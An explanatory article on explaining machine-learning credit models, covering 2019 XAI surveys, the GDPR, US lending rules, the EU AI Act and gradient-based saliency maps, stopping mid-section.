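# Explaining complex machine-learning models for regulators and users: the state of the field in 2019

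## What explaining a model means, and two surveys of the field in 2019

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a machine-learning system produces its outputs. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, as banks, hospitals and armed forces began to use, or wanted to use, systems whose calculations no person could follow. Two surveys describe the field in 2019, and they differ on what an explanation is for. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reviews the methods. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) reports on a large research effort funded by the US Department of Defense.

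### One refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down an application for a loan. A program produced the score behind the decision, and the applicant asks why. Banks do lend this way: the OCC (2026), the office that supervises US national banks, lists credit decisions among the ordinary uses of AI in a framework for its examiners. (Since an executive order of October 2026 the OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence".)

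The program is a *model*, a formula that turns facts about the applicant, called *features*, into an output, in this case a score. An algorithm, not a person, sets the numbers in the formula, called *weights*. It adjusts them until the scores match the *training data* as closely as possible. The training data here are records of past borrowers and whether they repaid.

In the simplest case the model multiplies each feature by one weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers:

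score = 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends if the score is zero or more. Someone who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has held a job for two years scores 3.0 − 3.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the bank refuses. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see that the debt subtracted 3.6 points, income and time in the job added 3.4, and another £2,000 of income would have been enough to get the loan.

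A *neural network* repeats this kind of arithmetic many times, in *layers*. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to the next layer. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero, and even this small step means that the weights no longer show directly how each input affects the network's output.

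A unit might compute debt − 0.5 × income, both in thousands of pounds, and output zero if the result is negative. For the applicant above, the sum is 12 − 15 = −3, so the activation is zero and an extra £1,000 of income leaves it at zero. For someone with the same income and £20,000 of debt, the sum is 5, and an extra £1,000 of income lowers the activation by 0.5. The weight on income is −0.5 in both cases, but its effect on the score depends on the rest of the application.

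A deep network stacks many layers of such units, and the effect of any one weight can depend on millions of others. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of explaining these networks to both their non-linearity and their number of parameters (weights and similar fitted numbers), which may outnumber the data points. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. If the bank gave the applicant every weight and every activation, the applicant would have a complete record of how the score was produced but still wouldn't know whether the debt or the short time in the job was the problem.

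A model like this is a *black-box model*, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The cause here is complexity, but secrecy has the same effect, for instance when a bank buys its model from a supplier that won't disclose how it works.

The bank can switch to an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow the calculation directly, like the weighted sum above. Samek and Müller put linear models and shallow decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) in this class. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules, so a tree with hundreds of branches would be too large to follow. Alternatively, the bank can keep its network and, after training, run a separate method on it to produce a *post hoc explanation*, such as "your debt counted most against you". Unlike an interpretable model's calculation,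 which is itself the explanation, a post hoc explanation comes from a second procedure that can misdescribe the network's calculation.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* covers one prediction, such as this refusal. A *global explanation* covers how the model behaves over many inputs, for example how it treats debt across all applicants. The main factor can differ between the two. Debt may matter most for most borrowers, while a short time in the job is the main reason for this refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect customers to care about local explanations, and developers, validators and regulators about global ones. That seems right for a regulator looking for discrimination, who will learn little from a single refusal.

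### A dispute over two words

Researchers often use "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Samek, Wiegand and Müller, called for more "interpretability". The abstract of the 2019 survey is largely the same text, but it calls for "explainable" algorithms.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability because they want supervisors to be clear about what they are asking for. In their usage, *explainability* is about the output, and whether someone can tell a person why the model recommended refusing an application, for example. *Interpretability* is about the inner workings, and whether a person can understand how the model arrived at that recommendation. An interpretable model is therefore always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable.

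NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk-management framework, uses the two words in nearly the opposite way. Explainability is about the system's mechanism (the "how"), and interpretability is about what its output means given its purpose (the "why"). This usage comes from experimental psychology. David Broniatowski set it out in a 2021 report for the agency, *Psychological foundations of explainability and interpretability in artificial intelligence*, in which interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. According to FinRegLab's summary of the report, Broniatowski thought explainability more useful to developers, and interpretability important to users and regulators.

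The difference could matter a good deal in practice if a rule required credit models to be "interpretable". Under the Financial Stability Institute's definition, a bank would have to make the inside of its network understandable, which may be impossible, whereas under NIST's it would have to give people a meaningful reason for refusing them credit, and a post hoc explanation might be enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the conflict with NIST in a footnote, and they also list several more definitions from financial authorities. US agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants the people affected to be able to understand how the outcome was reached.

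The terminology is unsettled. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) still described the two concepts as often conflated, and NIST is revising its framework. Whichever terms people use, a model that a person can follow is different from an explanation that someone adds afterwards.

### Samek and Müller: a survey of methods

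Wojciech Samek led the machine-learning group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, and Klaus-Robert Müller was a professor at the Technical University of Berlin. Their survey is the opening chapter of *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a Springer volume they edited with three colleagues. It is mostly a guide for people who build or study models, but they also wanted to persuade practitioners to use explanation methods more. Both had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the leading methods, so their praise for it is not neutral.

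They give four reasons for wanting explanations. The first is to find flaws. A model can do well on its test data by relying on an accidental cue. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to count but was reading its questioner's reactions. If the cue is in the test data too, accuracy figures won't reveal the problem, but an explanation can, sometimes from a single image.

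Another reason to explain models is trust, because a doctor who sees the grounds for a machine's diagnosis can weigh them against the rest of the case. Explanations can also serve science, since a researcher who trains a model to link genes to a disease may care less about its predictions than about which genes it used. The last reason is legal. Samek and Müller took the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to contain a right to explanation, giving a refused loan as an example, though they admitted it was unclear how this would work in practice.

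These reasons can conflict. Finding flaws requires an explanation that is true of the model, however people feel when they read it. But Samek and Müller also count reassurance as part of trust. They write that a patient with no medical knowledge will usually feel better after getting an explanation, even one that doesn't help check the decision. An explanation can therefore be reassuring even when the decision is wrong.

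They expect different recipients to need different explanations. A coarse picture, perhaps smoothed to look cleaner, may be enough for ordinary users. Developers want all the detail at full resolution, including the evidence against the model's answer. In medicine, a patient might hear that their blood sugar is too high, while the doctor learns of an unusual relation between several blood values. A hospital or the US Food and Drug Administration would care less about individual patients than about the patterns the model has learned from many of them.

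Samek and Müller also sort explanations by content, into four kinds. The loan column is an illustration added to their scheme.

| What the explanation is about | What a method might produce | For the loan model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned representations | A prototype image of what the network has learned about "car" | The mix of features that most excites one unit |
| Individual predictions | A *heatmap*, which colours an image's pixels by how much each one counted | The facts that counted against this applicant |
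| Model behaviour | Groups of similar heatmaps, each group a distinct strategy | The few typical routes to a refusal |
| Representative examples | Training cases that stand for a class or shaped the model | Past borrowers who influenced the score |

Individual predictions call for local explanations and model behaviour for global ones. The other two rows fit neither label neatly.

Even within one row, the answer depends on the question. "Why is this a car?" and "Why is this a car and not a truck?" can have different answers, and so can "Why did the bank refuse me?" and "Why did the bank refuse me and accept my neighbour?" Samek and Müller conceded that the field had no formal, universally agreed definition of explanation, and six years later Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no common definition of explainability.

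### Gunning and Aha: a programme built around the user

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched its four-year XAI programme in May 2017. David Gunning and David Aha described its progress in the summer 2019 issue of *AI Magazine*. Gunning had managed the programme and Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was evaluating it, so their article is also an insider account.

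DARPA defines an AI system as explainable if it can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. Only the first of these is about a decision already made. DARPA hoped users would know when a system was going to fail and when to trust it, and a heatmap of one image helps only a little with that. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the researchers were interested in the psychology of explanation.

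The programme was aimed at an "end user" who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether a recommendation deserves further investigation, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle along a route. At the bank, this is the loan officer. The applicant fits less well, because they don't need to know when to rely on the model and mainly want to know what went wrong and whether the decision was fair.

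Early AI systems, including expert systems, mostly worked by logical inference and could print a trace of the steps they had taken. A rule-based loan program might report that an applicant's debt exceeded a third of income, so rule 12 applied and the loan was refused. The trace is accurate because the program consists of those rules. Gunning and Aha report that such explanations still did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. An applicant who reads the trace learns that rule 12 applied, but not why the limit is a third of income. The systems were also too brittle to handle the complexity of the real world. The machine-learning models that replaced them performed better, but had no explicit rules that could be printed as a trace.

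So the two surveys differ on what makes an explanation good. Samek and Müller judge an explanation largely by whether the method picks out what the model relied on. A computer can test this without human readers, for instance by altering the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the model's score drops. Gunning and Aha grant that an automatic measure would be convenient, but they hold that an explanation is effective only if it helps people, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

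Each standard has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. A full printout of the weights is true to the model but useless to the applicant, while a fluent, invented reason might satisfy the applicant and be false. DARPA's approach gives some protection against invented reasons, which satisfaction ratings alone would miss, because users with a false picture of the model should be bad at predicting what it does next.

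The two camps read each other's work. Samek and Müller named the human use of explanations as an open problem. Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, a short article in *Science Robotics*, cited the Springer volume and put "starting from computers versus starting from people" first on their list of unresolved issues. They also expanded the set of users to include judges, developers and policy-makers who want to assess a system's fairness. In their view, the definition of interpretability depends on the domain. In lending, it might include a requirement that the score never falls when income rises.

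Predicting how an explanation method will affect people from the method's properties would take a theory of how people read explanations. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, found that no computationally precise theory of this kind existed, so researchers had to test explanations case by case. Yang and colleagues proposed one for saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark the pixels an output depends on. They suggest that without an explanation, people expect the AI to decide as they would themselves, and that people given an explanation compare it with the one they would have given. If that is right, a radiologist and a patient could look at the same map and come away with different beliefs about the model.

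## What laws and supervisors require to be explained

A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network can owe explanations to several people. An applicant it refuses may have a legal right to reasons. Its supervisor may expect proof that the model works. If the bank bought the model, the supplier may owe it instructions for reading the scores. These are the main duties in the European Union and the United States:

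| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they explain | In 2019 | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | The company behind an automated decision, to the person affected | The logic involved and the consequences | In force, with its meaning in dispute | In force; the EU's highest court finds a right to explanation in it |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The lender, to a refused applicant | The specific, principal reasons | In force | In force, but without the official guidance on algorithms |
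| Model risk guidance for banks (US) | The model's developers, to the bank's validators and examiners | Why the model is sound, and its limits | SR 11-7, from 2011 | A looser text, from April 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | The system's supplier, to the organisation using it | How to read the output; accuracy and limits | Did not exist | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Did not exist | Applies on paper, with no practical effect before December 2027 |

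### The GDPR and a missing word

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

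Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR set out the duties to inform. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what the company holds. All three use the same words. The company must disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling" (profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability). At least for decisions that fall under Article 22, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe "the significance and the envisaged consequences" for the person.

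None of these articles contains the word "explanation". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the word appears only in recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals are not binding on their own.

Samek and Müller took a side in a legal dispute, perhaps unintentionally, when they wrote in 2019 that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had started the dispute with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, first posted in 2016. They expected the regulation to create such a right in effect. They thought an adequate explanation would at least tell people how the input features relate to the prediction, and that neural networks would perhaps be the hardest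 to explain.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give before any decision, from an explanation of one decision, which it can give only afterwards. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only mean the general kind, because they apply when the company obtains the data. Article 15 uses the same wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they thought it should mean the same. They also cited the drafting history, in which the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text but the final version left it in the recital. They concluded that the regulation gave only a limited "right to be informed".

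Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in the same journal later that year. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, they argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most models give the same output for the same input, so someone who truly understood the system and knew their own data could work out why it had refused them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes their position as an objection that the question was misframed, because the rights together required explanation in practice.

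Under the narrow reading, the bank could tell all applicants in one published notice that it scores income, debt and time in the current job, and that high debt lowers the score. Under the broad reading, it would have to tell the loan applicant enough to understand why it refused that particular application.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports widespread doubt that the GDPR's disputed right to explanation would be effective even if it existed, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the regulation's rules. For instance, a decision is no longer "solely" automated if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

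Opinion had moved towards the broad reading of Article 15 of the GDPR by the time the AI Act was close to adoption. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, noted that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, had read the article as covering the reasons for a particular result.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a test case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, which had judged her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company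 challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

On 23 October 2019 that court ruled for CK. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had reached her score, and it had not justified withholding more. The ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to carry it out. The city refused because it considered that the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

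CK sued again, this time in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to hand over. The expert said it should give her the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

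The judges had reason to want checks because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on a profile that showed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 15. Before answering, the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a related case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. An agency therefore can't escape Article 22 by leaving the final refusal to the lender.

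On 27 February 2025, the Court held in CK's case that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. It reasoned mainly that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so a right to information that left out the reasons would defeat the right to contest. The Court used recital 71 to interpret the binding words of Article 15. Its judgment is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it rules out the view that a general notice in advance is enough.

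The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't do this by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step in detail. Nor can it plead that the calculation is too complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is a *counterfactual explanation*, like telling the loan applicant that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. (Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, had themselves proposed counterfactuals in 2017, with Chris Russell.)

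CK worried that Dun & Bradstreet might not be describing the profile it really used, and a counterfactual alone would not have settled this. The Court held that the company must also explain why the result it sent her differed from the actual one. A company that thinks the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In the hardest cases, a judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant cannot. The Court also found Austria's general rule against access where it would compromise a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR.

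The Court of Justice interprets EU law, but the national court decides the dispute, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after she had won it.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the member states seemed to have dropped the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In August the law firm White & Case wrote in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation.

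### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for far longer. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating, and amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its reasons, which lawyers call *adverse-action* reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them.

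A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, or that the refusal followed internal policy. The official commentary to Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if they seem odd. A lender that gives applicants a lower score because of the age of their car has to say so. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

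With a points-based score, a lender can choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. The commentary accepts more than one comparison group. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The comparison group is an example of a *baseline*, the reference against which an explanation measures the case at hand, and the choice can change the answer. Here is the invented loan model again, with two invented baselines:

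| Points from | Income | Debt | Time in job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refused applicant | 3.0 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 3.2 | −3.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of all applicants | 4.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 |

The applicant scores slightly better on debt than applicants who only just passed, and falls furthest behind them on time in the job, by 0.4 points. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls furthest behind on debt, by 1.2 points, and time in the job hardly matters. The lender could lawfully name either factor as the main reason in its letter. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender using one needs another method to get them.

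The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, issued two circulars on this problem. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that they can't be excused because the technology is too opaque to understand. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest item if it isn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

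The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. *CFPB rescinds dozens of regulatory guidance documents in major regulatory shift* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) reported the bureau's view that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights. On that view, the withdrawal removed no duties. The act and Regulation B still require a lender that uses a neural network to give specific reasons. A refused applicant's lawyer can still use the circulars' reasoning but can no longer cite it as the bureau's position, and lenders have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

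### What bank supervisors asked of a model

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bank will lose money by trusting a bad model. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on *model risk management*, which is how banks document, validate and monitor their models. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. It defined model risk as the harm that can result from acting on a wrong model or misusing a correct one.

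SR 11-7 divided validation into three tasks. The first was to judge the model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data made sense. For the loan model, a validator might ask why time in the job should predict repayment, and whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants. They would also vary the inputs to see whether the score changed sensibly. The second task was to monitor the model in use, in case customers or markets changed. The third was *outcomes analysis*, which compares predictions with what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default.

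The validators were to have some independence from the developers, and enough knowledge and standing to get a model changed. The guidance called this "effective challenge". Developers had to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it would fail. A bank still had to validate a model it bought from a supplier that kept the details secret.

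SR 11-7 did not require a reason for any individual decision, but validators have more difficulty judging a neural network's conceptual soundness if nobody can say what the network relies on. They can still perform outcomes analysis, because it needs only the model's predictions and the actual results.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance to replace SR 11-7, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists among the documents they rescinded. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text still covers conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, so a validator's work may not change much. But banks are under less pressure to follow the guidance, because the agencies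 state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. A neural network that only scores loan applications is neither, so the guidance still seems to cover it. But the guidance doesn't explain how a bank should validate a language model that assesses the same applications. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

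### Guidelines and drafts from 2019

Three official documents from 2019 influenced the debate without creating a right to an explanation. In April the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation suited to their expertise whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. It accepted that black-box models cannot always be explained, and recommended other safeguards in those cases, such as keeping records that an auditor could trace. The guidelines were voluntary, though the EU later drew on them for the AI Act.

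In the same month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper about medical software that keeps learning after approval. The proposal mainly covered how to handle changes to the software. A manufacturer would describe in advance which parts of the model it expected to change and how it would test each change, then report on performance in use. The FDA wanted transparency about updates, but it did not propose requiring software to justify each diagnosis to the patient. In 2022, Congress passed a law that allows changes to be approved in advance.

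In December 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published draft guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which they finalised in May 2020. It went further than the others in describing what an explanation might contain. It listed six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision (which it called the rationale), who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what the organisation had done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's impact. The loan applicant might want to know whom to complain to as much as how the debt affected the decision. The guidance has no statutory force, and it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the British rules on automated decisions.

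### The AI Act: two articles, several dates

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others have sensitive uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness (Annex III).

The European Commission's online text of *Article 13* sets out what a provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, must give a deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here has roughly NIST's sense of knowing what an output means for the task. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The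 provider has to describe the system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't seem to oblige every provider to build such means.

A refused applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, not directly from Article 13. Someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on most kinds of Annex III system, but not systems for critical infrastructure.

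Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR has provided that right for fully automated decisions since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Article 86 therefore mainly adds a right to an explanation when a person decides with the help of a score. If a loan officer considers a model's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank would still owe an explanation under Article 86.

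Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

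But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a Commission presentation on the proposed change that the Council of the European Union circulated, explained to national officials that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The final regulation kept this structure, so the right takes practical effect for credit scoring in December 2027.

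Even then, the act will apply to systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities are the exception and have until August 2030 to comply. On that wording, a bank that started using a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would not have to provide the documentation or the explanation.

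For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills part of the gap sooner. It lets consumers ask for a human review and a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation must contain, because the two laws use similar language, but notes that not everyone agrees.

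### Three demands on one model

Behind these rules are three different demands, and a bank can meet any one of them while failing the others.

A refused applicant needs reasons they can contest. The GDPR, Regulation B and Article 86 all serve this purpose, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes it the test of an Article 86 explanation. The reasons have to be short, true of the model and specific to the decision. The applicant can then object that the facts are wrong, for example because the debt belongs to someone with the same name, or that the criterion is bad, for example because two years in a job shouldn't count against anyone. The American letters help more with wrong facts than with bad criteria, because the lender need not say how a factor counted. Even good reasons reveal little about the quality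 of the model, since a lender could accurately report that its model marked an applicant down for being born on a Tuesday.

A supervisor or validator needs evidence from many cases that the model is sound. If 1,000 borrowers each have a predicted 5% risk of default and 120 default instead of about 50, something is wrong with the model, even if every refusal letter was accurate. But good aggregate figures don't help an applicant whose file contains another person's debt. They can also hide Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model predicts well by relying on a spurious correlation. A global explanation would help the validator detect this.

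Regulators, courts and the groups at risk need evidence that the model does not discriminate, which requires comparing outcomes across groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan, and the bank accepts 600 from one group and 400 from the other. Each refused applicant receives a letter that truthfully cites debt as the reason, but no single letter reveals the gap. The gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that affect repayment. But the bank can't dismiss it by pointing out that the model doesn't use ethnicity, since a postcode can indicate it indirectly.

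To measure the gap, the bank has to know or estimate each applicant's group, which the law often makes difficult. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The EU loosened this slightly in July 2026. The regulation that postponed Article 13 also lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice.

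## Saliency maps computed from gradients

A lender that must give an applicant reasons for a decision has to find out what its model relied on, as does a validator judging whether the model is sound. For a neural network, the most direct way to find out is to measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This rate of change is the *gradient*.

The gradient of the weighted-sum loan model is its list of weights, which is the same for every applicant, but a network's gradient varies from one applicant to the next. For example, the unit that compared debt with half of income had a gradient with respect to income of −0.5 for the borrower who owed £20,000 and 0 for the refused applicant.

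### From a class score to a picture

Researchers developed most gradient methods on image classifiers, whose features are pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps for a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and take the network's score for it. Networks usually turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, but the method uses the score itself, because the probability of "cat" can also rise when the score for "dog" falls.
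2. Differentiate the score with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also guides training, does this by working backwards from the score through the layers. A single pass gives the gradients for all the pixels.
3. Drop the signs and keep one number per pixel. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If their gradients are 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01, the pixel gets 0.07.
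4. Draw these numbers as an image, with the largest ones brightest.

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is often the case. In a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs, the team used saliency maps to draw boxes around the objects. With five guesses allowed per image, their system failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning system failed on 29.9%, but it had been trained on pictures with the objects' positions marked, while theirs had not.

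### A change in the score and the score itself

Samek and Müller objected in 2019 that this kind of map explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. As Samek, Wiegand and Müller had written in 2017, the bright pixels are the ones to change to raise or lower the network's score for "cat". If a leaf covers part of the cat's face, the map may highlight the leaf because changing those pixels would raise the score, even though the leaf did not contribute to the network's classification of the image as a cat.

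*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produces $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The gradient shows which investment to increase, but it ranks the two in the wrong order by contribution to the total. A refused applicant may well want to know both what to change and what produced the decision.

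Dropping the signs also loses information, because the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for dropping them. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are balls. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs.

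### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Even as an account of change, a single gradient can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a very small network to show one way this happens:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

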